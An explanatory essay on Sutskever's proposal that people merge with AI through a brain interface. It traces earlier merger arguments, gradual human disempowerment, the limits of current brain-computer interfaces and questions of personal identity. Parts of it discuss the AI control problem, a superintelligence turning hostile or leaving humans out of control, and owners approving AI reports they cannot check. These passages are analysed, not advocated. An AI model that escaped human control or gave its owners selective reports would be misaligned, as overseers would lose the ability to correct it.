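# Ilya Sutskever's proposal that people become part AI

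## What did Sutskever say, and what problem was merger meant to solve?

Ilya Sutskever is a machine-learning researcher who co-founded OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, and now heads the start-up Safe Superintelligence. In November 2025 he suggested that people could keep a real part in a world of very powerful AI if they became partly AI themselves, through a device connected to the brain. He called this a solution but said he did not like it. His answer took less than three minutes of an interview that lasted more than an hour and a half.

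According to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025), Sutskever co-wrote the 2012 AlexNet paper, which helped start the boom in deep learning, and was OpenAI's chief scientist until 2024. He took part in the brief removal of Sam Altman as OpenAI's chief executive and later left the company. According to Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026), Safe Superintelligence had raised $7 billion by August 2026 and had not yet shown a product.

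Superintelligence usually means an AI far more capable than any human at nearly every mental task. Sutskever emphasizes learning, and has in mind an AI that can learn to do any job, as a gifted fifteen-year-old might, rather than one that already knows how to do them all. Alignment is the work of making an AI pursue the aims and values its makers or users intend. A brain-computer interface, or BCI, is a device that records signals from the brain, sends signals into it, or both. Elon Musk's company Neuralink makes a BCI implant. Merger means joining a person and an AI so closely that the AI's thinking is part of the person's own. A phone with an excellent assistant does not count, because the assistant's reasoning stays in the phone and the owner sees only its output.

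### The argument of November 2025

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel released the interview on 25 November 2025 under the title *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*. Merger came up about an hour in, during a discussion of alignment, and Sutskever's remarks just before it affect how to interpret the proposal.

Sutskever had proposed that AI companies try to build an AI that robustly cares about sentient life. He thought this might be easier than building one that cares only about humans, because the AI would itself be sentient and because minds seem to model others with the same circuits they use to model themselves. Patel objected that nearly all sentient beings would then be AIs, eventually quadrillions of them, so the criterion seemed a poor way to keep humans in control. Sutskever granted that it might not be the best criterion. He added that capping the power of the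 most powerful superintelligence would help a lot, though he was not sure how to do it, and that some kind of restraint or agreement would be welcome. He worried that a strong enough system could pursue even a sensible goal so single-mindedly that people would dislike the result. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reported that Altman and OpenAI's Greg Brockman now also want the labs to agree on such limits, with safeguards required before each step up.

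Patel then asked what it would look like for AI to go well, and how to protect an equilibrium that might include misaligned AIs and bad actors.

Sutskever starts his reply by assuming that the first several superintelligences do care for sentient life, or love humanity. He stressed that somebody still has to bring this about, but if they manage it, he can see things going well "at least for quite some time".

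Sutskever said that in the short term, everyone might have a universal high income and do well on it. But in the long run, he said, governments and political structures change and eventually stop working; they have "a shelf life". An income that depends on a particular political arrangement would therefore end when that arrangement did.

So he turned to a different arrangement, in which every person has an AI that does their bidding. He had no objection to this if people could maintain it indefinitely. The AI would earn money for its owner, argue for the owner's needs in politics, and write a short report on what it had done. The owner would read the report and tell it to keep going. But Sutskever thought this would be precarious, because by then "the person is no longer a participant".

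Sutskever's solution to this problem is for people to merge with AI. If they become "part-AI with some kind of Neuralink++", the AI's understanding is "transmitted wholesale", so they understand whatever the AI understands and have no report to approve. When the AI is in some situation, they are fully involved in it too. Neuralink++ is only a name for something far beyond today's implant. Sutskever gave no design for it and did not discuss whether a machine's understanding can pass into a brain at all, which is an open question.

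Sutskever hedged heavily at first, then endorsed merger more firmly. When he first brought up the long-run equilibrium, he said there was an answer and added, "I don't like this answer, but it needs to be considered." Just before naming Neuralink++, he said, "I don't like this solution, but it is a solution." Yet he closed with "I think this is the answer to the equilibrium", a much stronger claim than that the idea needs to be considered. He never said what he disliked about it. Patel didn't ask or raise any objection to merger, so Sutskever never had to defend it. Patel's next remark was about whether the hold emotions still have on people after millions of years is an example of successful alignment, and they went on to discuss evolution.

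### Merger comes after alignment

Sutskever's proposal is easy to mistake for a plan to survive a hostile AI, partly because others have proposed merger for that reason. In a 2017 blog post quoted in Truthdig's *Sam Altman's Dangerous Singularity Delusions*, Altman wrote that humans could either serve as the "biological bootloader for digital intelligence" and fade away, or work out what a successful merge looks like. On that view, people would merge with AI to avoid being left behind or wiped out.

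Patel had asked about an equilibrium that included misaligned AIs. Sutskever also used the word "equilibrium", but he addressed a different problem. He began by supposing that the first superintelligences care for sentient life, and misaligned AIs play no role in the rest of his argument. By the time he introduces Neuralink++, people are safe and well off but have no part in what happens. Nothing in his argument suggests that wiring one's brain to a hostile AI would make one safer, and merger as he described it would offer nothing if the first superintelligences turned out not to care about anyone.

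An older comparison of Sutskever's shows the problem that merger is meant to solve. In TIME's *Ilya Sutskever*, a profile from his years at OpenAI, he cited the human baby as proof that a less intelligent being can get far more capable ones to act in its interests. Parents care deeply about their children's well-being, so "it can be done". This is a hopeful model of alignment, but even a baby with good parents has no say in where the family lives or how it spends its money, and could not understand the discussion. Babies grow out of this, but people living alongside a superintelligence would not unless something in them changed. Neuralink++ is a proposal for what that change might be.

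### What he had said in 2023

The idea was at least two and a half years old by then, and he had earlier been more enthusiastic about it. When Patel first interviewed him, in 2023, he asked whether Sutskever would be satisfied in what amounted to an AI retirement home once artificial general intelligence (AI that roughly matches people in all areas) had arrived. Sutskever thought AI might help people find meaning, as the best meditation teacher in history might. He also expected the world to change so much that people would find it very hard to understand it or know how to contribute. He thought some would therefore choose to become part AI, to expand their minds and help solve the hardest problems of the time. He called the prospect of doing so himself "very tempting."

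That October he told MIT Technology Review much the same in a long interview, though Mollman (2023) noted in Fortune that he generally kept out of the press. CoinMarketCap's *Blurring the Lines to OpenAI's Vision of a Future* quotes him as saying that "many people will choose to become part AI", which he admitted might sound crazy by today's standards. Business Today's *OpenAI cofounder says humans might become part AI when superintelligent machines rise* (2023) reports that he might be among the first to do it.

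Sutskever gave nearly the same reason for merger in 2023 and 2025. He argued that the world will become too hard for an unaided person to follow, and that joining with AI would restore their understanding. He even repeated the line about change being the only constant in both of Patel's interviews. But the role he gave to merger changed. In 2023 he described it as an attractive choice that some people, or many, would make for themselves. By 2025 he described it as what keeps a whole society in balance, which seems to require that most people do it, and he had gone from tempted to reluctant. He has not explained the change, though he may simply find merger less appealing as a necessity than as an option.

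Another remark from the 2023 interview helps explain why participation matters to him. He said he would find it very unexciting if people built a powerful AI and governments then ran society however the AI told them to. He would much rather people stayed free to make their own mistakes. Someone with that view will not be content with a comfortable future in which people no longer make decisions.

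He does not seem to have publicly returned to the idea of merger in 2026. News about him that year was mostly about his company, such as SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026).

### Why it might be precarious not to take part

Sutskever did not say why a person with a loyal, hard-working AI would be in a precarious position. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) had offered a reason ten months earlier in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They argue that economies, states and cultures serve people tolerably well largely because they need people to run them. People influence these systems deliberately when they vote, strike, boycott and choose what to buy. They also influence them without intending to. For example, a state that needs taxpayers, clerks and soldiers has a reason to educate them and keep them more or less willing. Kulveit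 and colleagues suspect that this unintended influence may matter more, and that people overlook it because nobody has seen a society without it.

Labour has taken about 60% of American national income for over a century, and those wages are the main source of the money consumers use to steer the economy. If AI replaces the workers, the wages stop. If taxes on AI profits then fund the state, it has much less reason to represent its citizens. Automated police and armies would remove another check on the state, since human soldiers can refuse an order.

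The nearest thing to evidence is the rentier state, a country that lives mainly on oil or similar revenues. Where governments do not need to tax, citizens take less part in politics, and rulers can use the money to keep the elites and the army loyal. This evidence is only suggestive, because an oil state still needs human officials and soldiers. It shows what happens when a government depends less on its people, and we can only extrapolate to a government that does not depend on them at all. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, observes that they assume uninterrupted technical progress while people gradually lose power. That assumption may not hold as a forecast, but it matters less for Sutskever's question, which only arises once superintelligence exists.

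Kulveit and colleagues have a better argument about universal high income than Sutskever does. He said only that political arrangements change, but a change might as easily be for the better. They give a reason to expect it to hurt the recipients. A government funded by its citizens' taxes needs their work and cooperation. If it instead distributes wealth produced by AI, citizens depend on the government, which gives it more power over them and leaves them with less influence over it. Redistribution would solve the economic problem by making people rely on the state, which is also under pressure to become less responsive to them.

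None of this requires a hostile AI. Kulveit and colleagues say that aligning individual AI systems with their designers' intentions is not sufficient, because a society can drift away from human interests even while each AI in it follows its instructions. This partly fits Sutskever's argument, in which a problem remains after alignment. But he was supposing AIs that care for sentient life, which is more than following instructions, and an AI that cared about people might also make sure they kept some power of their own. In that case the long-run problem would be smaller than he suggested, though it would be as large as he said if the AI cared for people more as a kind guardian does.

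The two accounts differ over the personal AI. Suppose that someone's AI gives up a point on property law in return for a better pension rule, and reports that it has secured the pension. The owner cannot tell whether this was a good trade, and after twenty years of such reports could not take over the negotiating if the AI began to do it badly. Nobody on the other side of the negotiation needs the owner, either. Owning the AI and its earnings may not help for long. Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's example of the English landed aristocracy, who started the industrial revolution in a strong position and still lost power to entrepreneurs. Neuralink++ is meant to address the owner's ignorance. Whether anybody would need the human half of a merged person is a separate question, and the arrangement's survival may depend on the answer.

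Yet Kulveit and colleagues list AI delegates among their possible remedies. A delegate would argue for a person's interests with high fidelity and would be better able to keep up with the competition that is pushing humans out. This is very close to what Sutskever called precarious. But they give the idea only one line and admit that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan, so it would be wrong to make much of the disagreement. Another proposal on the list is closer to his concern. It would require AI systems or their outputs to be highly understandable to humans, so that people can still find their own way through law or science. Like Neuralink++, this aims to let people follow what is going on, but it changes the AI instead of the person. Kulveit and colleagues warn that the more value a limit on AI sacrifices, the stronger the incentive to get round it, and making AI always wait for people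 to catch up would probably sacrifice a lot. Neuralink++, if anyone could build it, would avoid that loss by helping people keep up.

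## Who proposed merging with machines before, and why?

The American psychologist J. C. R. Licklider wanted to join people and computers because he spent so little of his working day thinking. In 1957 he tracked what he did during the hours he regarded as work. He reported in *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (Licklider, 1960) that about 85% of his supposed thinking time went on getting into a position to think. He once spent several hours calculating to put six sets of measurements into comparable form, then compared them in a few seconds. He admitted that one man's record was a poor sample.

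Licklider proposed a partnership in which people would set the goals, ask the questions and judge the results, while computers did the clerical work and tested hypotheses. The computer would have to answer quickly enough to help people while they were still formulating a problem. At the time, a user might formulate a problem one day, spend the next with a programmer and wait until the following week for a printout. Licklider hoped that brains and computers would be "coupled together very tightly", but he had in mind better programming languages, memory and input and output equipment. He did not suggest an implant, and his partnership falls short of a merger because the computer's reasoning stays in the computer.

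Licklider did not expect the partnership between people and computers to last. He was willing to concede that machines alone would do the best thinking in the distant future, but he expected "a fairly long interim" first, in which people and computers would make the main advances together. A study group working for the US Air Force had estimated that machines would not do much militarily significant thinking on their own until 1980. Licklider figured that this left five years to develop the partnership and fifteen to use it, though he added that the fifteen might be ten or 500.

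Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, predicted in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) that minds greater than human ones would appear, probably between 2005 and 2030. They might be AIs, or people connected to computers so intimately that they counted as superhuman. He called the second possibility intelligence amplification, and thought it was probably much easier than building an AI from nothing, since a human brain already works. So far he has been wrong, at least about brain interfaces, which have advanced much less than AI.

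Vinge had hoped that amplifying people would also be safer, partly because it "allows our participation". That remark, made in a parenthesis, anticipated Sutskever's reason for merger by 32 years. But Vinge came to doubt that amplification was safer. One of his reviewers had pointed out that it could create a sinister elite, and Vinge added that because humans evolved to treat competition as deadly, a mind built from scratch might be kinder than an amplified person. He also imagined what would happen to people who were not amplified. At best, he thought, their superiors would treat them kindly and perhaps let them appear to be the masters of godlike slaves. Sutskever's AI owner, who approves reports without being able to judge them, is in a similar position.

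According to Fortune (2026), the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil predicted in his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near* that AI would reach human level around 2029 and that people and computers would essentially merge around 2045. His 2024 sequel is subtitled *When We Merge with AI*, and he now advises Subsense, a company that develops brain-computer interfaces. He argues that people have always expanded their minds and should continue to do so. In Fortune's *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* (2026), he describes putting language and purpose into a machine as "a way of us expanding who we are". This is a very broad idea of expansion. If an AI extends humanity simply because humans made it, then AI can't leave anyone behind, even people who understand very little of what it does.

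### Elon Musk and the third layer

Elon Musk has made the best-known case for merger. He founded Neuralink in 2016, and in January 2024 a paralysed man named Noland Arbaugh became the first person to receive its implant, according to Vance's LIFE magazine story *The Merge*. At the World Government Summit in Dubai in February 2017, Musk said that a high-bandwidth brain interface "maybe solves the control problem and the usefulness problem" (Fortune, 2017). The control problem is how to stop an AI more intelligent than people from acting against them. The usefulness problem is that people might have nothing left to contribute, even if the AI were harmless.

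Bandwidth is the amount of information a connection can carry in a given time. In TNW's *Elon Musk is convinced we need to become machines or risk being* (2017), Musk says computers have a bandwidth of a trillion bits a second and people have about ten.

The blogger Tim Urban interviewed Musk at length that spring and published the fullest account of his thinking, Wait But Why's *Neuralink and the Brain's Magical Future*. Musk pictures the brain as having two layers, the limbic system, which produces feelings such as hunger and fear, and the cortex, which reasons and plans. He wants to add a "digital tertiary layer". He says people already have a weak version, since a phone gives its owner abilities that presidents lacked twenty years earlier. The stronger version is an AI, reached through a brain interface, that feels as much a part of oneself as the other two layers do. "It's not some thing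 that you offload to, it's you," Musk said. Just as a hungry person says "I'm hungry" and doesn't attribute the hunger to their limbic system, someone whose AI layer solved a problem would feel that they had solved it. If they disagreed with the AI, they would feel in two minds.

Urban found this idea hard to keep clear in his mind. One night he suddenly saw that the AI would be him, but when he tried to explain it to a friend the next day, he confused them both. This may be partly because Musk describes only what merger would feel like. People feel their hunger as their own without knowing how the limbic system produces it, and they could presumably feel an AI's conclusions as their own without knowing how it reached them. That might satisfy Musk, but Sutskever wants the person to understand whatever the AI understands.

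Musk thinks the main obstacle is how slowly people get information out of their heads. He told Urban that output had even slowed as people went from typing with ten fingers to typing with two thumbs. Speech is not much better, because the speaker has to compress a thought into words and the listener has to guess what the words left out.

Musk's safety argument was that if talking to people takes too long, an AI will go its own way. The more separate it becomes, he thought, the more likely it is to turn on them, and nobody can be sure that a separate and vastly more intelligent AI will want what is good for people. With a fast enough connection, the AI would no longer be "other". He also hoped that billions of merged people would make decisions about the future together, so that no single person or company held all the power. Without merging, he said, people would be useless or kept like house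 cats, and he added that a house cat's life was "a good outcome, by the way". The argument's weak point is its assumption that a fast connection would make the AI share the person's aims, which Musk did little to defend.

Urban objected that even with an implant, a person would think far more slowly than a computer. Musk agreed that more bandwidth would not solve everything but called it "directionally correct", and asked what other direction anyone would choose. He wanted the merged interface to arrive before digital superintelligence had gone too far. He guessed that people without disabilities could use the technology in eight to ten years, depending on regulators and on how well it worked for disabled people.

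Musk still connects bandwidth with safety, but his reasoning has changed. In September 2026 he told Chinese state television that communication between people and AI would be too slow even if the AI were friendly and willing to serve. 每经网's *下一个10年押注人类带宽 马斯克布局生物增强* (2026) reports that he now puts the peak rate of human communication at about 100 bits a second and compares an AI talking to a person with a person talking to a tree. He said that anything that speeds up human communication would improve the alignment of people and machines. The new figure is ten times his old one, but this makes no practical difference, because a person sending 100 bits a second would still need more than 300 years to send what a computer sends in one second.

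In 2017 he had feared that a neglected AI would turn hostile. Now he supposes that the AI is willing to help but people can't tell it enough. This claim is more modest and easier to believe, since an assistant can serve people better if it knows more exactly what they want. But telling an AI more gives no protection against one that knows what people want and doesn't care. 凤凰网's *马斯克：下一个10年押注人类带宽* (2026) nevertheless describes Neuralink's ultimate goal as a symbiosis that would remove the danger AI poses to society. It also reports that Musk admits present devices fall far short of the bandwidth he has in mind.

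Musk doesn't seem to be counting on merger to arrive in time. 赵's *马斯克最新访谈* reports that he told The Economist in July 2026 that AI might surpass human intelligence in about five years and that humans were unlikely to be in control in ten. He proposed that rival AI companies review each other's models. In October, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence Could* (2026), he revised his old warning that humanity might be only a "biological bootloader" (a bootloader is a small program that starts a larger one), suggesting that this could count as success if superintelligence spread beyond Earth. Someone who accepts that outcome has less reason to merge with machines.

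### Sam Altman and Merge Labs

Altman used the same phrase in 2017 for the future he wanted people to avoid. In *The Merge*, he argued that two species that both want to be dominant will come into conflict, because only one can be. He concluded that a merge was "probably our best-case scenario", with everyone on one team and caring about the others. He reported that people in Silicon Valley mostly expected it between 2025 and 2075.

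He defined merging loosely. People might put electrodes in their brains or "just become really close friends with a chatbot". He thought the merge had already begun, because phones tell people what to do and social media feeds determine how they feel. These examples weaken his argument. Close friends can still fight over who is in charge, so befriending a chatbot would not turn two species into one. And by his own account, the feeds had made him addicted, angrier and less able to concentrate. If that was an early stage of the merge, the machine was controlling the person, which is roughly what he hoped merging would prevent.

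By June 2025, Altman had become calmer. He wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* that "the merge happens slowly" and that true high-bandwidth brain interfaces might arrive by about 2035. He expected at least some people to "plug in" and many others to live much as before. His plan for safety was to solve alignment first and then make superintelligence cheap and widely available. He had once treated merger as humanity's best hope, but now he treated it as a choice for some. Sutskever's view changed in the opposite direction.

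Altman co-founded a brain-computer interface company, Merge Labs, in a personal capacity with the researchers Mikhail Shapiro, Tyson Aflalo and Sumner Norman and the entrepreneurs Alex Blania and Sandro Herbig. OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it was investing in the company. Merge Labs grew out of a project at Forest Neurotech, a non-profit research group, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI invests in brain-computer interface developer Merge Labs* (2026). It hopes to connect with neurons through molecules and ultrasound, without placing implants in brain tissue. Bloomberg put the seed round at $252 million and TechCrunch at $250 million. Gülen (2026), in *OpenAI secures largest stake in $250 million Merge Labs seed round*, reports that OpenAI invested the most and that the round valued the company at $850 million.

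Merge Labs' stated mission has little to do with the reasons in Altman's essay. OpenAI's *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026) describes the mission as "bridging biological and artificial intelligence to maximize human ability, agency, and experience". OpenAI says it invested because brain interfaces will give people a natural way to interact with AI. The company statement that Gülen quotes lists restoring lost abilities, supporting healthier brain states and creating things "alongside advanced AI". Neither text mentions rival species or a fight for dominance, and people who work alongside an AI are still separate from it. A company raising money is unlikely to bring up human extinction, so Altman may well still believe what he wrote in 2017. But Merge Labs could achieve everything in these statements without reducing the conflict he described.

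### What Sutskever added

Sutskever took both the device and its name from Musk, and the fear that unaided people will fall behind was already old by 2025. He doesn't need Altman's argument about conflict, because he assumes AIs that already care about people. Enlarging the mind had tempted him in 2023, but by 2025 he saw it as a way for people to keep understanding and taking part in what AIs do in their name.

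Musk's concern about whether people will remain useful is the closest to Sutskever's, but it is different. A courier for a company run by AIs is useful but may have no idea what the company is doing or why. A person merged with AI might follow every step of a negotiation and have a real say in it, yet add nothing that the AI lacked. Sutskever's proposal would help with the courier's ignorance, but it wouldn't necessarily make anyone useful.

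Sutskever's proposal also needs information to flow from the AI to the person. Musk mostly complains that people's output is slow, which a device could speed up with read access, the ability to record brain activity. For an AI's understanding to reach a person, the device would need write access, the ability to change that activity. Musk's plans include both, and he talked to Urban about sending whole concepts from one brain to another. But a device that only let people give instructions faster would partly achieve what Musk wanted in 2026, while the AI's owner in Sutskever's proposal would still not understand the matters they were giving instructions about.

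The largest change is the timing of the merger. Licklider wanted people and computers to work together while each could do things the other could not, and he expected the partnership to end once machines could think well enough alone. Sutskever assumes that machines have reached that point, and proposes to begin a lasting partnership then.

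## Could an interface make an AI's understanding a person's own?

Suppose an AI discovers that a bridge is going to fail. A brain interface might carry commands out of the AI owner's brain, so that the owner could order repairs just by thinking. It might carry information in, so that the owner receives the stress figures without looking at a screen. Or it might give the owner a structural engineer's understanding of why the bridge will fail, without the owner having studied engineering. Sutskever's proposal requires this kind of understanding, because he wants what the AI knows to pass over "wholesale". An owner who only received the figures faster would still have to trust the AI's interpretation of them.

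### What devices do now

Today's implants mostly carry commands out of the brain. Faisal (2026), in *Neuralink Wins FDA Approval for First US Pivotal Brain-Implant Trial*, describes Neuralink's N1 as a coin-sized device that sits in the skull. A surgical robot inserts the N1's electrode threads into the motor cortex, the part of the brain that controls movement. The device has 1,024 electrodes, according to Basenor's *Neuralink's ALS Patient Kenneth Can Think to Speak Again*. Software interprets the brain activity they pick up and moves a cursor.

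Twenty-one people were using the implant in January 2026, according to Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026), and by November the company counted more than 30. Seven of the British participants had surgery in London between October and December 2025, as UCLH Biomedical Research Centre's *Seven patients now participating in Neuralink trial* reports. Other companies are at an earlier stage. Paradromics, for example, received permission in November 2025 for a first clinical study at three American sites, according to University of Michigan Health.

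On 25 November 2026 Neuralink announced that the US Food and Drug Administration had approved LINK, which the company calls the country's first pivotal trial of an implantable brain interface. A pivotal trial gathers the main evidence a company needs before it can ask to sell a device. LINK will enrol adults with severe paralysis from ALS, a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling the muscles, and will test whether they can use the experimental implant to move a cursor, type and operate assistive technology. Silverman notes in *Elon Musk's Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* that Neuralink has not said how many people will take part or how long the trial will run.

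Figures for cursor speed with brain implants come from weak sources. The Machine Herald (2026), an AI-written news site, reports rates of over 10 bits a second, and ElonX's *Neuralink statistics*, a fan-kept table, lists a record of 9.51 for Noland Arbaugh, the first person to receive a Neuralink implant. *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse* (2026) reports about 5 to 6 bits a second for people using an ordinary mouse and less than 0.5 for people using a device that needs no surgery. The tests differ, so these figures don't show that Arbaugh beats a mouse, but the best implants seem to match the hand at pointing and clicking. Neuralink users have also typed up to 40 words a minute by imagining finger movements, and the company hopes to reach 140 by decoding speech.

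University researchers have had success decoding speech from brain activity. In 2023 Willett and colleagues decoded a woman's attempted speech at 62 words a minute, but got about one word in four wrong. Card, Wairagkar and colleagues (2024), in *An Accurate and Rapidly Calibrating Speech Neuroprosthesis*, cut the error rate to 2.5% for a man with ALS, using a vocabulary of 125,000 words, though he conversed at only about 32 words a minute. They later reported that he averaged about 56 words a minute at home. According to Neurotech Reports, a related system at the University of California, Davis, turns a man's brain activity directly into a voice with no detectable delay, and he can change its intonation and sing simple melodies.

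Devices that write to the nervous system are much cruder. Flesher, Downey and colleagues (2021) stimulated the touch area of a paralysed man's brain whenever the robotic arm he was controlling touched something. This roughly halved the time he took to pick up and move objects. Cochlear implants let many deaf people follow speech by stimulating the auditory nerve. Holz and colleagues (2025) reported that a chip under the retina gave 26 of 32 people with a common form of blindness a meaningful improvement in vision after a year. All these devices deliver sensations that the recipient still has to make sense of, and none of them makes anyone understand something new.

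Some companies hope to avoid surgery. *'The pieces are finally in place'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Bridge Neurotech wants to read brain activity through the skull with ultrasound and is enrolling volunteers for its first human study. Its founder says implants have reached only around a hundred people. Another company, Conduit, is trying to turn thoughts into text with a headband. In *Why I'm leaving OpenAI to build telepathy*, Bashkansky (2026), a researcher at Conduit, predicts that people will use such headbands to direct AI agents in 2027. She imagines the company starting work on general writing to the brain by 2030, and AI feeling like "a sixth sense and another limb" by 2035. She calls these scenarios optimistic but highly plausible, though she works for the company. Even in her forecasts, writing to the brain comes years after reading from it.

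### Ten bits a second

The brain might limit even a better device. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, Zheng and Meister (2024) estimate that human behaviour conveys about 10 bits a second, where a bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. They choose tasks with a clear standard of success, work out how many different things the person could have done, and count only the differences that matter to the task. In typing, for example, they count which key a person hits but not how hard.

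They calculate I = H(A) − H(A|C). H(A) measures the uncertainty about what a person will do in the next second, and H(A|C) is the uncertainty left once you know the task and everything that has happened so far. If the person makes no mistakes, the second term is zero. An expert typist copies 120 words a minute, or ten characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, which gives 10 bits a second.

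Slow fingers don't seem to explain why people process information so slowly. The speedcuber Tommy Cherry once inspected a Rubik's cube for about 5.5 seconds and then solved it blindfolded. A cube has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, so he took in 65 bits, or nearly 12 bits a second, during a stage that required little movement. A champion who memorized a shuffled pack of cards in 12.74 seconds took in about 18 bits a second.

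The figure of 10 bits a second is rough. Zheng and Meister's examples range from about 5 for memorizing binary digits to 28–45 for reading English and up to 50 for recognizing objects. Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist at Case Western Reserve University, told Zimmer (2024) that they had left out the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip, and that counting these would make the rate vastly higher. But he found their argument "pretty airtight" for conscious tasks. Following an AI's reasoning is a conscious task, so his objection does little to support Sutskever's proposal.

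In *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, Angle defends the detailed implants made by his company, Paradromics. He points out that a speed camera needs a sharp picture to read a number plate, even though the number is only a few characters long. Similarly, a device may have to record a great deal of brain activity to recover one slow decision. He also thinks experience contains far more information than decisions do. Someone who throws a basketball left when shown a picture of a cat and right when shown a dog makes a one-bit choice each time, but also sees the picture, feels the ball and adjusts the throw. These are good reasons to build better implants, but they don't show that the player could decide faster.

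Zheng and Meister predict that Musk would communicate with a computer at about 10 bits a second through an implant, and suggest he use a telephone instead. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador told Scientific American that "no amount of neural engineering may be able to bypass" the limit. Zador is right to say "may", because the measurements come from people using their ordinary senses and muscles. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, says these measurements leave open the possibility that thought runs faster inside the brain. But he expects diminishing returns from adding electrodes. More electrodes let a device carry more signals, though the amount a person can use also depends on how quickly they can form, choose and absorb ideas.

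The brain's storage capacity is probably not the problem. Zheng and Meister calculate that someone who absorbed 10 bits a second for a hundred years, without sleeping, would acquire less than 4 gigabytes. They put the upper limit on what the brain's connections could hold at about 50 terabytes, over ten thousand times as much, though they call that limit a vast overestimate. The brain might therefore have room for an AI's knowledge if a device could change the connections directly, but nobody knows which connections it would have to change.

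### Following a thousand agents

A rough calculation from assumed figures shows how much an interface would have to convey. Suppose a person reads 250 words a minute, and a token, the piece of a word that language models work with, averages three-quarters of a word. The person then reads about 5.6 tokens a second. If the person's AI works as a thousand agents, each writing 50 tokens a second, they produce 50,000 tokens a second in total, and the person could read about 0.01% of them. An interface 100 times faster than reading would convey about 1%, the output of eleven agents.

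The result depends heavily on the number of agents, since the same interface could convey everything from only ten. It also assumes, optimistically, that the person can use whatever arrives. Meister told Scientific American that the brain's inability to pursue many thoughts at once is a deep mystery, and he and Zheng observe that even chess grandmasters consider possible moves one at a time. Someone who received eleven streams of reasoning might still have to attend to them in turn.

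One reply is that nobody needs to follow everything. Most of those tokens would be drafts, checks and dead ends, and a mathematician can understand a proof without going through every failed attempt to find it. A good summary might fit easily into 1% and still be far more detailed than the short report in Sutskever's example. The owner could also ask for more detail wherever something looked odd.

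That would be a real improvement, but it would still be a report. The AI would choose what to include, and the owner couldn't check that choice without looking at some of what it left out. Spot checks would help, as they do for auditors, but Sutskever wanted to get beyond an arrangement in which the AI does the work and the owner approves an account of it. A faster interface would allow a longer account, but the owner would still have to trust the AI that wrote it.

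### Why a thought can't simply be copied

The philosopher Nick Bostrom objects in the second chapter of *Superintelligence* (2014) that a faster connection would be no use if the brain couldn't interpret what arrived. Computers can exchange files because they share standard formats, but brains have no standard format for concepts. Each brain develops its own way of representing them, which depends on its experiences, its genes and chance, and it probably spreads each concept over large, overlapping groups of neurons. There is no simple way to match the neurons of one brain with those of another so that a thought could be transferred directly. People instead put their thoughts into language, which the listener's brain has to interpret.

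Brain scans give Bostrom some support. Tang, LeBel and colleagues (2023) trained software decoders to reconstruct the gist of stories from listeners' brain activity. A decoder trained on one person's scans did barely better than chance on another's. But Tang and Huth (2025) found a way to adapt a decoder to a new person with about an hour of scanning. So brains differ, but software can learn to translate between some of them, at least for reading out the gist of a story.

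Bostrom considers a device that would translate in both directions. He argues that building one would probably be as hard as building human-level AI, so it offers no shortcut to superintelligence. This matters less for Sutskever's proposal, which assumes that superintelligence already exists. The superintelligence could presumably help design the interface.

Kaj Sotala and Harri Valpola offer another way around the problem in *Coalescing Minds* (2012). They imagine an artificial extension of the brain, which they call an exocortex. They argue that the cortex seems to process different kinds of information in much the same way everywhere, and that its areas learn to exchange information with each other. The brain and an exocortex built on the same principles could therefore learn each other's signals. Nobody would have to work out beforehand what the signals mean, just as a baby's brain learns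 to interpret signals from its eyes without being given their meanings.

If a brain can learn to interpret a new stream of signals, Bostrom asks, why not send the same information through the eyes or ears, which already work well and need no surgery? An exocortex might do better than the senses if it connected to areas that handle abstract ideas, because it could affect a thought while the person was still forming it. But no experiment has shown this, and even brains that adapt to each other's signals have to learn to do so. Users of cochlear implants often need months of practice before speech sounds clear, even though they already know the language.

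Conveying an idea that the person has never had would be harder still. Someone who knows no engineering has no pattern of brain activity for metal fatigue that a device could switch on, so the device would have to build one, along with the ideas it depends on. Jiang argues that physical skills would be hard to upload like files, though stimulating the brain might help people learn them faster. A pianist's skill depends on that pianist's hands, muscles and hearing, so a copied pattern of brain activity would not fit someone else's. He leaves open whether a device could write facts and abstract concepts into the brain, which Sutskever's proposal requires. That might be easier, since a theory of metal fatigue doesn't depend on a particular person's body. But it would require extensive changes to the brain, which raises the question of what would happen to the person.

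### Whose understanding would it be?

The philosopher Susan Schneider argues in *Artificial You* (2019) that a person might not survive merging with AI. People who expect to survive often assume that a person is a pattern of memories, beliefs and ways of thinking, and survives in any material that preserves the pattern. Schneider objects that a computer could run two copies of the pattern, and they couldn't both be the original person, so having the right pattern isn't enough. Enhancement also changes the pattern, and she finds no principled way to say how much change a person can survive. If a person is instead a living brain, replacing the brain with chips would kill them, even if the result had all their memories. Schneider doesn't claim to know which view is right, and she thinks the uncertainty is a reason for caution.

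Concerns about copying and replacement matter less for Neuralink++, because Sutskever talked about people becoming part AI and didn't mention copying anyone or removing neurons. Someone who believes that a person is a living brain could accept an addition that left the brain working. The amount of change is a more serious worry, because an AI's understanding might far exceed everything the person knew before.

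The usual reply is that people already survive enormous changes. A woman of forty shares few memories or beliefs with the child she was at four, but nobody thinks the child died. Derek Parfit explained this in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) with overlapping chains of memories, intentions, beliefs and other psychological connections. The woman needs few direct links to the child, as long as enough connections hold from each day to the next. Parfit suggested that at least half the usual number would be enough. On this view, a merger spread over twenty years could be much like growing up. A sudden merger would be riskier because someone who suddenly understood vastly more might abandon many old beliefs and plans at once, although new knowledge alone need not break the chain.

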